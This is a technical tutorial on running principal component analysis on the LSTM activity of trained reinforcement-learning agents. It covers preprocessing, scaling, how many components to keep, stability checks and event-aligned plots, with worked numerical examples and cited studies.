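# Principal component analysis of recurrent activity in trained reinforcement-learning agents

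## Recurrent agents and principal components

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In current work the agent is usually a neural network. Many agents contain a recurrent layer, a group of units whose activity at one time step depends on their own activity at the step before, which gives the agent a memory. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that replaces many correlated measurements with a few new quantities that keep most of the variation. To learn what a trained agent remembers, researchers often record the activity of its recurrent layer and run PCA on the recording.

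In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to forage in patches that slowly run out of reward and to decide when to leave for a fresh one. The agent decides sensibly, staying longer when the next patch is farther away. Its recurrent layer has 256 units, each of which holds one number at every step, so a run of 3,600 steps produces 921,600 numbers. No unit is labelled "reward so far" or "time since arrival". The analyst therefore needs a method for finding which patterns in these numbers correspond to something in the task, and then has to find out whether the agent's decisions depend on them.

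### Why an agent needs memory

At each time step, the agent receives an observation and returns an action. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed, usually by assigning a probability to each possible action. Many agents also compute a value estimate, a prediction of future reward, which the training procedure uses to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. An episode is one run of the agent in its task, from start to termination.

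A task is partially observable when a single observation does not contain everything the agent needs to choose the right action, as is often the case. In one such task, from *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019), the agent sees two flashes on a screen, a fraction of a second or more apart, and must then wait for exactly the same interval before moving its gaze to a target. The screen does not show how long the interval was, but a recurrent layer can supply this missing information.

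The layout of that agent is typical. A vision network compresses the image, a recurrent layer of 128 units combines the result with information retained from earlier steps, and two further networks turn the recurrent layer's output into a policy and a value estimate. The foraging agent has the same layout, but with a distance sensor instead of the screen. Its recurrent layer also receives the reward and action from the previous step, so its units may come to track past rewards or actions as well as features of the surroundings.

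### The LSTM layer

Both agents use long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent layer with gates that control what it stores, erases and outputs. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024) traces LSTM's central ideas to the 1990s and cites two other agents that relied on it, AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2. Transformers have since displaced LSTM in language modelling.

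An LSTM layer carries two lists of numbers from step to step, with one entry per unit in each: the cell state c, its internal store, and the hidden state h, its output. Write x_t for the input at step t. The update is then

```
input gate      i_t = σ(W_i x_t + R_i h_(t-1) + b_i)
forget gate     f_t = σ(W_f x_t + R_f h_(t-1) + b_f)
output gate     o_t = σ(W_o x_t + R_o h_(t-1) + b_o)
candidate       z_t = tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_(t-1) + b_z)

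cell state      c_t = f_t × c_(t-1) + i_t × z_t
hidden state    h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)
```

Training adjusts the matrices W and R and the biases b, which then stay fixed while the researcher records activity. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between -1 and 1, and × multiplies unit by unit.

The input gate sets how much of the new candidate z_t enters the cell, and the forget gate sets how much of the old content remains. With the forget gate at 0.9 and nothing coming in, a stored value shrinks by a tenth at each step and falls to about half after seven steps. With the forget gate at 0.9 and the input gate at 0.1, the cell holds a running average of recent candidates, the sort of quantity an agent would need to track its rate of reward. With both gates close to 1, the cell adds up the candidates, so a unit that receives a constant input acts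 as a counter.

Trained networks do learn that last solution. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) showed that an LSTM can count without limit, and that LSTMs trained on tasks that require counting use dedicated units for it. The simple recurrent network and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM with fewer gates, cannot count this way with finite precision.

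The hidden state is the cell state passed through the second tanh and scaled by the output gate, so the choice of which state to record matters for any analysis. Suppose that one unit's forget and output gates stay very near 1 and that its cell state starts at 0 and gains 0.1 per step. After 10, 20 and 30 steps, the cell state is 1, 2 and 3, while the hidden state is about 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995. The cell state grows steadily with time, but the hidden state rises quickly and then levels off, changing by only 0.03 over the last ten steps. PCA on these two records can therefore give different components for the same agent in the same episode.

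The policy and value networks take the hidden state as input, so the contents of the cell state reach them only through the output gate. According to *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015), this gate lets a cell keep information that is not useful for the current output but may be useful later. A unit can store a number for hundreds of steps with its output gate almost shut, and during that time the number has almost no effect on what the agent does. Some LSTMs also have direct connections from the cell state to the gates, as described in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015), so a stored value can affect the gates even while it is hidden from the policy. Deverett and colleagues ran their PCA on the cell state, so their components describe what the agent stores, which can differ from what its policy receives.

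### Deriving the components

Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, introduces PCA with a ball on a spring. The ball moves back and forth along one line, but the experimenter does not know this and films it with three cameras at odd angles. Each camera gives two coordinates, so every instant yields six numbers that all reflect a single motion. The experimenter can use PCA to look for that line. In a recurrent layer, the units' activations take the place of the camera coordinates, and nobody knows beforehand how many dimensions underlie them.

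Researchers arrange the recording in a matrix X with T rows, one per time step, and one column per unit. If there are several episodes, they stack them. For example, *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) describes flattening an array of time steps, parallel runs and units into one matrix of samples by units. Shuffling the rows does not change the components PCA finds, so any smooth course over time that a component shows comes from the activity itself and from the way the analyst plots it.

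The first operation is to centre the data by subtracting from each column its mean, so that the analysis concerns departures from average activity. Next comes the covariance matrix,

C = XᵀX / T,

a square table with one row and one column per unit. (Software often divides by T - 1, which changes nothing of substance.) The diagonal holds the variance of each unit. The other entries hold the covariances, which are positive when two units rise and fall together and negative when one rises as the other falls.

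Now choose a direction in the space of unit activities, that is, a list v of one number per unit, scaled so that vᵀv = 1. Projecting the recording onto it gives one number per time step, s = Xv. The variance of these numbers is

sᵀs / T = vᵀXᵀXv / T = vᵀCv.

The first principal component is the direction that makes this as large as possible. To maximise vᵀCv while keeping vᵀv = 1, introduce a multiplier λ and set the derivative of vᵀCv - λ(vᵀv - 1) to zero. The result is

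Cv = λv.

Only the eigenvectors of C satisfy this equation. The matrix stretches or shrinks them without turning them, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ gives vᵀCv = λ, so the eigenvalue is also the variance along its eigenvector. The first component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. *Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) describes the data as a cloud shaped roughly like a stretched ellipsoid, with the components as its perpendicular axes, ordered from longest to shortest.

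The entries of v are called loadings, one per unit. The projected values s are called scores, one per time step, and researchers plot them against events in the task. The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which equals the summed variance of the units. Authors differ slightly in how they use these terms. The tutorial *It's a long way to the top (if you wanna biplot)* uses "loadings" for the eigenvectors, as here, whereas *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* distinguishes between the weights used to compute scores from the measurements and the loadings used to reconstruct the measurements from the scores. In ordinary PCA the weights and loadings are the same.

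A case with two units fits on paper. Let the covariance matrix have the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5): each unit has variance 5, and they tend strongly to move together. (These must be cell states, since a quantity confined between -1 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1.) The eigenvalues solve

(5 - λ)² - 4² = 0,

which gives λ = 9 and λ = 1. For λ = 9 the equation Cv = λv requires the two loadings to be equal, so v = (0.71, 0.71), and the score is proportional to the sum of the units. For λ = 1 the loadings are equal and opposite, v = (0.71, -0.71), and the score is proportional to the difference. The total variance is 10. The sum direction explains 90% of it and the difference direction 10%.

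If the centred activities at some moment are 3 and 1, the scores are 2.83 on the sum direction and 1.41 on the difference direction. Rebuilding the activity from the first component alone gives 2 and 2, which keeps the total but loses the difference. The sign of each component is arbitrary, since (-0.71, -0.71) solves the equation just as well as (0.71, 0.71), so a component's "rise" or "fall" at some event can be interpreted only by looking at how the units contribute to it.

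Suppose a later part of the network responds only to whether the first unit's activity is above the second's. Its response then depends only on the 10% direction, and the 90% direction is irrelevant. The derivation above ranks directions by variance alone, without using the task or the agent's actions. Shlens lists the idea that large variances have important structure among the assumptions of PCA, and calls it a strong and sometimes incorrect assumption.

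Because PCA is restricted to straight, perpendicular axes, it can also miss the variable that generated the data. Shlens gives the example of a person on a Ferris wheel, whose position depends only on the wheel's angle. The path is a circle, so PCA needs two components to describe it, and neither is the angle. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, make the general point for neuroscience that principal components describe the data but may not match the factors that produced it.

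### From neural recordings to agents

Neuroscientists had to analyze large numbers of units before reinforcement-learning researchers did. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* calls PCA the most common way to project recordings from many neurons into a few dimensions. It reports that, across many brain areas and tasks, most of the variance in the firing of hundreds of neurons lies in far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Activity projected into two or three dimensions can be plotted as a path.

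Elman applied principal component analysis to an artificial network as early as 1991. He trained a simple recurrent network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar. He then froze the weights, ran the training sentences through the network, saved the hidden activity after each word and took the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix. He did this because the dimensions that matter to the solution in a distributed representation are spread across units and need not align with any single unit, which is still a reason to use the method.

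Elman found that the second component helped to mark whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. For the sentences "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", the paths along this component differed slightly after the first word and merged after the verb, when the number of the subject no longer mattered. When a relative clause stood between the subject and the verb, the paths stayed apart until the main verb. Some other structure appeared in much lower-ranked components. Elman plotted the first component against the eleventh to show how the network kept track of clauses inside clauses.

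Later authors argued for applying neuroscience methods to artificial networks more generally. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, reviewed how methods from computational neuroscience could help explain deep networks. The primer *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) recommends using the same tools, including PCA, on both kinds of network so that researchers can compare them. This comparison is a large part of the appeal for work on agents, because researchers may have neural recordings from an animal performing much the same task.

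An agent is also much easier to record from than an animal, because the researcher can read every unit exactly, for as many episodes as needed. But these exact readings remove one of the usual arguments for PCA. Shlens argues for trusting the large components partly because the small ones are mostly measurement noise, and *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out that artificial networks do not normally have the trial-to-trial noise of real neurons. A component with 1% of the variance in an agent's recurrent layer is activity that the network computed, and it may have a function.

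### Summary, information and use

A sentence such as "the first component represents elapsed time" can make any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim about a principal component is that it summarizes the agent's recurrent activity well. Explained variance is enough to test this, without any information about the task.

A stronger claim is that the component carries information about a task variable, meaning that knowing the score improves predictions of the variable. Experimenters test this by fitting a predictor that takes the score as input, then checking its predictions on episodes not used to fit it. Because the experimenter fits the predictor, its success does not show that any part of the agent makes the same prediction. Success also does not always identify a single variable. In the foraging task, the reward in a patch decays by a fixed formula with the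 number of steps the agent has spent there, so a score that tracks either quantity also tracks the other.

The strongest claim is that the agent uses the component, meaning that the agent's behaviour would change if the component's score changed while the rest of the activity stayed the same. Researchers cannot establish this from recordings alone and have to intervene on the activity.

Evidence for one claim about a component does not guarantee the next. In the two-unit example, the sum direction summarizes the activity very well but is useless for reading out the difference. Elman's eleventh component explained little variance but still helped reveal the structure of clauses. His network's hidden activity also distinguished successive relative clauses in sentences where the prediction task did not require it, so the network seems to have carried information it did not use. Wispinski and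 colleagues found activity in their agent that resembled a decision variable rising to a threshold, as in recordings from foraging monkeys, but they warn that the agent does not necessarily decide that way.

Recent work increasingly distinguishes between decoding a variable from principal components and showing what that variable does in the computation. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that, in a network trained to remember a location on a track, the first two components formed a loop that mapped onto the track and were enough to decode position accurately. Information about speed was present throughout training, but the rank of the speed-related component changed as the network learned, so a component's rank is a poor guide to what it encodes. Because decoding had not shown what such variables do in the computation,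 the researchers then built more direct tests.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) uses canonical correlation analysis to find the directions in trained agents' activity that correlate most strongly with behaviour, then tests them by intervention. When the researchers set an agent's activity along these directions to values from a well-practised run and randomised it along all the others, the agent skipped its usual exploration and reached its best route in about 50 steps instead of about 250. When they randomised only these directions, the advantage disappeared. This is good evidence that the agent uses these directions, but they were chosen for their correlation with behaviour. PCA doesn't take behaviour into account, so a similar intervention is needed to show that an agent uses a leading principal component.

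## Preparing the recordings and choosing components

PCA finds the directions of greatest variance in the matrix the analyst supplies. Before running it, the analyst chooses which state to record, which time steps and episodes to include, and whether to rescale each unit's activity. Each choice changes the covariance matrix and can change which direction becomes the first component. Afterwards, the analyst chooses how many components to keep, and the common rules for this often give different numbers.

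### Which activity goes into the matrix

Two studies of timing agents recorded different states and found different components. Deverett and colleagues used the cell state, and their first component behaved like a counter, rising from the first flash to the second, then falling back to its starting value over the same interval. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained an agent to mark every fourth frame of a video and ran PCA on the hidden state of its 256 LSTM units. Their first two components, which explained 56% and 28% of the variance, oscillated, the first with a period of four steps. The tasks also differ, since one agent measures a new interval on each trial while the other repeats a fixed one, so we can't tell from these results how much the choice of state contributed. Recording both states in one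 agent would isolate its effect.

The rows of the matrix need not include every time step. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* used only the last 200 milliseconds of each stimulus, joined across about 5,000 trials per task. This keeps the differences between trials and leaves out most of the change within a trial. Other analysts align the recordings to an event, average across repetitions, and run PCA on the averages.

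*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) shows that the covariance matrix of the full recording is the sum of two parts, one from the trial averages and one from the deviations of single trials from those averages. Averaging discards the deviations, so the components can change completely.

Suppose cell-state unit A takes the values -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2 over the first five steps of every visit to a patch. Unit B stays at 3 during half of the visits and at -3 during the other half, perhaps because it stores which of two patches the agent is in. Over all time steps, A has a variance of 2 and B has a variance of 9, so the first principal component is B, which accounts for 82% of the total variance. Averaging over all visits makes B 0 at every step, so the first component becomes A, which accounts for all of the remaining variance. Averaging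 the visits to each patch separately would preserve the variation in both units.

The number of distinct rows also limits the number of components. If an agent's activity repeated exactly every four steps, the recording would contain only four distinct rows. Four points span at most three dimensions after centring, so three components would explain all the variance, however many units the layer had.

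Pooling several phases or episodes raises a further problem, because every row counts equally. Let w_k be the share of rows that come from phase k, C_k the covariance matrix within that phase, and d_k the difference between the phase's mean activity and the overall mean. The covariance matrix of the pooled data is then

C = Σ w_k (C_k + d_k d_kᵀ).

Longer phases therefore get more weight. The foraging agents trained by Wispinski and colleagues spent about 122 steps in a patch and about 58 steps travelling to the next, so roughly two thirds of the rows in a complete recording would come from inside patches. The term d_k d_kᵀ adds covariance that exists in neither phase alone, because many units shift together when the agent switches phases. The first component may then mostly separate foraging from travelling.

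The same effect appears in brain recordings. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026) divided activity in the mouse visual cortex into distinct states. The average covariance between neurons, relative to their variance, was substantially greater across states than within them.

Pooling can also make unrelated signals look like one. Kobak and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial neurons and two task parameters that each have two possible values. The neurons' activities had a correlation of zero when every combination of values had ten data points, but 0.8 when two of the combinations had 100 points and the others had ten. If one parameter moves the first neuron to 1 or -1 and the other does the same to the second, 200 points with matching signs and 20 with opposite signs give a correlation of (200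 - 20) / 220, or 0.82, before any noise. The first component then lies along the diagonal and mixes the two parameters, although each neuron depends on only one of them.

A trained agent creates this kind of imbalance itself, because its choices determine where it goes. A good forager, for example, is rarely in a nearly empty patch. Kobak and colleagues correct for imbalance by averaging within each combination and giving every combination the same weight. With an agent, the researcher can also start extra episodes in the rare situations. *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021) uses 240 evaluation episodes in each wind configuration, combining 15 starting places, two starting times and eight headings. Equal numbers of episodes can still give unequal numbers of rows, because an episode that ends early contributes fewer.

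Centring each episode on its own mean, rather than on the mean of the whole matrix, removes every constant difference between episodes. If a unit held a steady signal for the distance between patches, that signal would disappear.

### Raw or standardised units

Standardising divides each unit's centred activity by its standard deviation, so that every unit has a variance of 1. PCA on standardised data uses the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix. Whether to standardise matters most for cell states, which have no upper limit.

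An LSTM layer of 128 units might have one cell-state unit that counts from 0 to 50 in every episode, while the other 127 stay between -1 and 1 and do not correlate with it. The counter's variance is (51² - 1) / 12, or about 217. Each of the other units has a variance of at most 1, so no direction among them can have a variance above 127. The first component therefore has a loading of 1 on the counter and 0 on every other unit, and it explains at least 63% of the variance. If the other units have a variance of 0.1 each, it explains 94%. A steady rise in this component's score would show that the layer keeps time, but not that the activity of the population as a whole follows time.

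After standardisation, the same counter accounts for 1/128 of the total variance, or 0.8%. It also has little variance in the hidden state, about 0.02 even with the output gate fully open, because tanh flattens the count within three steps.

The counter that Deverett and colleagues found could reflect a few units with a very large range or many units that rise together. The component's loadings show which, and they are always worth plotting for cell states.

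A worked example from SOCR, a statistics teaching resource at the University of Michigan, shows a similar effect in real data. It uses six clinical and imaging measures from 33 people in a study of Parkinson's disease. One measure accounts for 76% of the total variance. In the raw data, the first component explains 87% of the variance and has a loading of 0.93 on that measure. Standardising the data reduces the first component's share to 53%, and none of its loadings exceeds 0.5.

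SOCR recommends raw data when all the variables share meaningful units, and standardised data when their units are arbitrary. Recurrent units fit both descriptions. Their activities are the same kind of quantity, but training can compensate for small activity with a large outgoing weight. A unit that varies by 0.01 and has a weight of 100 affects the next layer as much as a unit that varies by 1 and has a weight of 1, so raw variance is a poor measure of influence. However, standardising inflates units that barely change, and these may have no effect on the network. Running PCA both ways takes little compute, and if a component appears in only one of the two analyses, its rank is probably due to the scaling.

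### How many components to keep

A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order. The analyst looks for an elbow, where the curve stops falling steeply, and keeps the components before it. SOCR warns that real scree plots are often smooth and that readers disagree about where the elbow is.

Many researchers instead keep enough components to reach a fixed share of the variance. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes* that five to eight components explained 90% of the variance in the 64-unit recurrent layer of each of the five agents they analysed. The threshold is arbitrary, and 80% is also common.

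The participation ratio needs no threshold. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i².

If one component has all the variance, the ratio is 1. If N components share it equally, the ratio is N. When the analyst works with shares of variance, which add up to 1, the ratio is simply 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For a spectrum of six components the calculation looks like this:

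| Component | Share | Cumulative share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.3136 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.0196 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.0064 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.0036 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.0036 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.3568 |

The participation ratio is 1 / 0.3568, or about 2.8. A threshold of 80% of the variance gives three components and a threshold of 90% gives five, while the elbow in the scree plot comes after the first component. Because these rules give different answers for the same activity, calling an agent's activity "five-dimensional" means little without stating the rule used.

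*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* describes the participation ratio as roughly the number of dimensions needed for 80% of the variance. That works for the spectrum above, but it can be far off when the spectrum has a long tail. If one component has 50% of the variance and 100 others have 0.5% each, the participation ratio is about 4, yet reaching 80% takes 61 components. Because the formula squares each component's share, small components add little to the ratio, even when together they hold half of the variance. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, a study of brain-computer interfaces, uses both the 80% count and the participation ratio to check that its result does not depend on the measure.

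The participation ratio also depends on the size of the layer. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries of the covariance matrix, which allows Dahmen and colleagues to write the ratio as

PR = N / (1 + v² + (N - 1)(m² + s²)).

Here N is the number of units, v is the standard deviation of their variances, m is the mean of their covariances, and s is the standard deviation of their covariances, with v, m and s each divided by the mean variance. If v and m are 0 and s is 0.1, the correlations between units are weak and average zero. The participation ratio is then about 39 for a layer of 64 units and about 72 for a layer of 256. Four times as many units give less than twice the dimensionality because the many weak correlations add up. Comparisons between agents with layers of different sizes have to allow for this.

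Standardisation can also change the participation ratio greatly, because a large v lowers it. If none of the units correlate with each other in the example of the counter and 127 units, each with a variance of 0.1, the ratio is 1.1 for the raw data and 128 for the standardised data.

### Comparison with shuffled data and held-out data

Parallel analysis keeps only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than chance would produce. Even unrelated, standardised variables yield some eigenvalues above 1 in a finite sample, as *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Covariance in High Dimensions* (2025) explains, so the analyst needs to know how large these chance eigenvalues are. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) traces the method to a 1965 proposal by Horn and describes a popular later version that shuffles each column of the data separately.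 This preserves each unit's values but destroys the relations between units. In *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* (2021), Altan, Solla and colleagues shuffled their data 200 times and kept each component whose eigenvalue exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues of the same rank.

In the standardised Parkinson's data, SOCR's first eigenvalue was 3.20, above the shuffled-data threshold of 1.90, and its second was 1.22, below the threshold of 1.49. Parallel analysis therefore keeps one component. The older Kaiser criterion, which keeps every component of standardised data with an eigenvalue above 1, gives two.

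Parallel analysis has a known weakness: large components can hide smaller ones. The eigenvalues of standardised data add up to the number of variables, which is six here. The first component has an eigenvalue of 3.20, which leaves an average of 0.56 for the other five. The second eigenvalue is more than twice that average, but its threshold comes from shuffled data in which no component is as large as the first. Dobriban and Owen's modified procedure removes the large components before testing the next ones.

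The activity of recurrent agents often changes slowly, so neighbouring rows of the recording are nearly identical. This smoothness alone can produce a few dominant components, as it does even in independent random walks. Shuffling the time steps destroys the smoothness and makes the eigenvalues expected by chance too small, so too many components pass. A fairer comparison shifts each unit's recording by a different random number of steps, which preserves how that unit changes over time but breaks its relation to the other units.

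Cross-validation tests how well a given number of components predicts held-out values. SOCR holds out a random tenth of the entries, fills the gaps with column means, fits k components, and measures the error on the held-out entries. When this is repeated for each tenth, the mean squared error is 0.6662 with one component, 0.6661 with two and 0.8021 with three. Two components give the lowest error, but the difference from one is far smaller than the standard error of about 0.07, so these data are not really enough to choose between them.

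A held-out entry in an agent's recording is usually too easy to predict, because the same unit had almost the same value one step earlier. Analysts can avoid this by setting aside whole episodes. They still have to hold out some of the units in those episodes and predict them from the rest, because projecting complete new rows onto more components can never increase the reconstruction error. Since an agent's activity contains no measurement noise, the prediction error on the held-out units may keep falling until the number of components, k, is close to the size of the layer.

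Altan and colleagues tested several rules on artificial recordings of 96 channels built from six underlying signals. When the channels were linear mixtures of the signals, the 90% threshold, the participation ratio and parallel analysis all correctly gave six. After a strongly nonlinear transformation, all three overestimated the number, sometimes by more than 400%. Parallel analysis still worked when the nonlinearity was mild. Because hidden states pass through tanh, the number of components an analyst keeps may well exceed the number of variables the agent tracks. Multiplying each channel by a random factor between 1 and 10 lowered most of the rules' estimates. The artificial data had no order in time, so the test does not show how well parallel analysis works on slowly changing activity.

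None of these rules uses information about the task. Wispinski and colleagues plotted the variance explained by each of the first ten components but highlighted the second, which explained 14%, because an exploratory analysis showed that it captured several effects known from foraging monkeys. This is a reasonable way to find a candidate, but searching through several components is more likely to turn up a chance resemblance than testing one chosen in advance, so the match needs confirming in new episodes or other agents.

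### What the discarded components contain

The usual reason for dropping the small components from brain recordings is that they are mostly noise. Altan and colleagues used PCA this way to remove added noise from artificial neural data, and it worked very well when the channels were linear mixtures of the signals.

An agent's recording lacks this noise, because a trained LSTM always produces the same activity from the same starting state and inputs. Differences between episodes come from what the agent observed and did. Wispinski and colleagues' agents sample their actions from distributions that the policy network sets, and Singh and colleagues' simulator releases puffs of odour at random times. This randomness changes what the agent experiences, and the recurrent layer responds to those changes. In Singh and colleagues' agents, the first five to eight components explain 90% of the variance.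 The other 10% lies in the remaining 56 to 59 dimensions, and all of it depends on the agent's history.

*The spectrum of covariance matrices of randomly connected recurrent neuronal networks* notes that activity in such networks often extends into as many dimensions as there are neurons, and that recurrent connections can amplify fluctuations that appear as small eigenvalues. Some low-variance components may therefore be by-products of the connections, with no role in the task. Dropping these components is harmless when the aim is a readable plot, but only an intervention on the running agent could show that its behaviour does not depend on them.

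### Signs, rotations and swaps

The sign of a component is arbitrary and, according to SOCR, can depend on the algorithm, the software library and even the computer. One convention is to make the loading with the largest magnitude positive. But if the two largest loadings have opposite signs and nearly equal magnitudes, a small change in the data can flip the whole component. When comparing two analyses of the same agent, it is safer to choose the sign that makes the loadings correlate positively with those of a reference version.

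Equal eigenvalues leave more than the sign open. In the spectrum above, components 5 and 6 both have 6% of the variance. If Cv = λv holds for two directions v_5 and v_6 with the same λ, then for any numbers a and b

C(a v_5 + b v_6) = λ(a v_5 + b v_6).

Every direction in the plane of v_5 and v_6 is therefore an equally good component, and the software returns an arbitrary perpendicular pair in that plane. A plot of the score on component 5 alone has no special meaning, although the plane as a whole does.

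In a finite recording, close eigenvalues cause nearly the same problem as equal ones. A common rule of thumb, due to North, puts the sampling error of an eigenvalue at about λ√(2/n), where n is the number of independent samples. If this error is similar to the gap between two neighbouring eigenvalues, their directions are not well determined. Components 3 and 4 above have shares of 10% and 8%, a gap of 2 percentage points. With 100 independent samples, the error on the larger share is about 1.4 points, close enough to the gap that the directions may be unreliable. With 1,000 samples, the error is about 0.4 points and the directions are reasonably reliable. Neighbouring time steps are not independent, so n for an agent may be closer to the number of episodes than to the number of rows.

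Climate scientists often meet this problem because they apply PCA to many simulations of the same planet. Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, examined two Southern Hemisphere pressure patterns that usually appear as the second and third components. In observation-based data, their shares of the variance differ by only about one percentage point. The patterns swapped order in 93% of the simulations from one climate model and in none from another. The usual remedy is to match each component to the most similar one in a reference dataset, or to project every dataset onto the reference components.

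Matching loadings in this way works for repeated recordings of one agent, but not for agents trained separately, because unit 7 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 7 in another. For separately trained agents, a researcher can instead run them through the same events and compare the scores. With either method, component 2 in one agent may correspond to component 3 in another.

### Checking stability

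For a split-half check, the analyst randomly divides the episodes into two groups, runs PCA on each, and compares the components. Each episode should stay whole, because splitting by time step would put nearly identical activity from neighboring steps in both halves. If v and w are the unit-length loading vectors of the same component in the two halves, the absolute value of vᵀw is 1 when their directions agree and 0 when they are perpendicular.

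Comparing components one at a time can make a stable result look unstable. Suppose one half gives v_5 and v_6 while the other gives (v_5 + v_6)/√2 and (v_5 - v_6)/√2. Every comparison yields 0.71, which looks like mediocre agreement, although both pairs span the same plane. It also helps to check how much variance the leading components from one half explain in the other half. If they explain nearly as much as that half's own components do, the leading components are stable as a group, even if the individual components are not.

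Shields and colleagues ran a related check on three long climate simulations by repeating PCA in 16 overlapping 100-year windows. For the leading pattern in the North Atlantic, 88%, 88% and 100% of the correlations between windows were above 0.8, compared with 44%, 34% and 30% for the third pattern. Part of this instability reflects real change in the simulated climate. An agent's components could also vary between windows if its behaviour changes over a long episode.

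The bootstrap measures uncertainty by drawing rows with replacement to make a new dataset the size of the original, repeating the PCA, and doing this many times. In SOCR's example, the first three components explain 83.1% of the variance, and 95% of 1,000 resampled datasets gave a value between 81.2% and 89.9%. The original value lies near the bottom of this range, probably because resampled data contain duplicate rows, which make them look simpler. For an agent, the analyst should again draw whole episodes. The analyst also has to match components and align their signs before comparing loadings across resampled datasets, or the loadings of a stable component could cancel when averaged.

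These checks measure only how much the components depend on which episodes were recorded, and the lone counter would pass all of them. The checks also don't show whether another agent, trained the same way from different starting weights, would have similar components, so Singh and colleagues repeated their analysis on the five best of 14 trained agents.

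## Aligning components to events and relating them to task variables

Stability checks show that a component is a consistent direction in the agent's activity. To find out what it might represent, researchers compare its scores with what happened in the task. They usually begin by choosing an event, such as arrival at a patch, aligning the recordings to it and plotting the average score before and after.

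### Event alignment

Suppose an agent arrives at a patch K times over all its recorded episodes, with arrival k at time step e_k. The analyst chooses a window, for example from 20 steps before each arrival to 40 steps after it, and calculates the score at every offset τ in the window:

s_k(τ) = vᵀ(x(e_k + τ) - m).

x is the vector of unit activities at that step, v is the vector of loadings, and m is the mean activity from the original centring. Every window has to use the same v and m, because a separate PCA for each window would produce different axes and the scores would have no common scale.

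The analyst then averages the scores at each offset within a condition, such as all arrivals after a long journey, and plots one curve per condition. Because projection is linear, projecting the averaged activity gives the same curve.

Each curve also needs some indication of how much single arrivals differ from one another, either the standard deviation or a couple of dozen single traces. These are more informative than the standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the average and shrinks as arrivals accumulate. With a standard deviation of 1 and 400 independent arrivals, the standard error is only 0.05. Agents can produce thousands of arrivals, so a band of one standard error may be too thin to see even when no single arrival resembles the average.

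The result can depend heavily on which event is used for alignment. In *Discovering precise temporal patterns in large-scale neural recordings*, Williams, Poole and colleagues cite studies of smell in which aligning neural activity to odour delivery instead of the animal's inhalation led researchers to underestimate the fidelity of the neural code by a factor of two to four.

The analyst can align a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as a visit to a patch, to its start or its end. Suppose one visit lasts 10 steps and another lasts 20. If the score counts steps since arrival, the two traces coincide when aligned to arrival but differ when aligned to departure, where they reach 10 and 20. If the agent instead leaves when the score reaches 10, the score rises by 1 per step in the short visit and by 0.5 in the long one, so the traces diverge after arrival and meet at departure.

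Neuroscientists have looked for this second pattern in monkeys that watch moving dots and report the direction of motion with an eye movement. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2023), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 neurons at once in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex. The first principal component explained about 44% of the variance during the early part of the decision. Its average scores for different motion strengths began to diverge about 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared, and for one of the two choices they converged again just before the eye movement.

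Convergence of the curves at the end of a behaviour is stronger evidence for a threshold when it occurs before the agent acts than when it appears only at the action itself. Many agents receive their previous action as an input, so their activity will look alike after every departure simply because they have just departed.

### Events of unequal length

When visits differ in length, the average far from the alignment event includes only the long visits. Suppose half the visits last 10 steps with a constant score of 1, and half last 20 steps with a constant score of 2. Although the score never changes within a visit, the average aligned to arrival is 1.5 for 10 steps and then jumps to 2, while the average aligned to departure is 2 until 10 steps before the end and then drops to 1.5.

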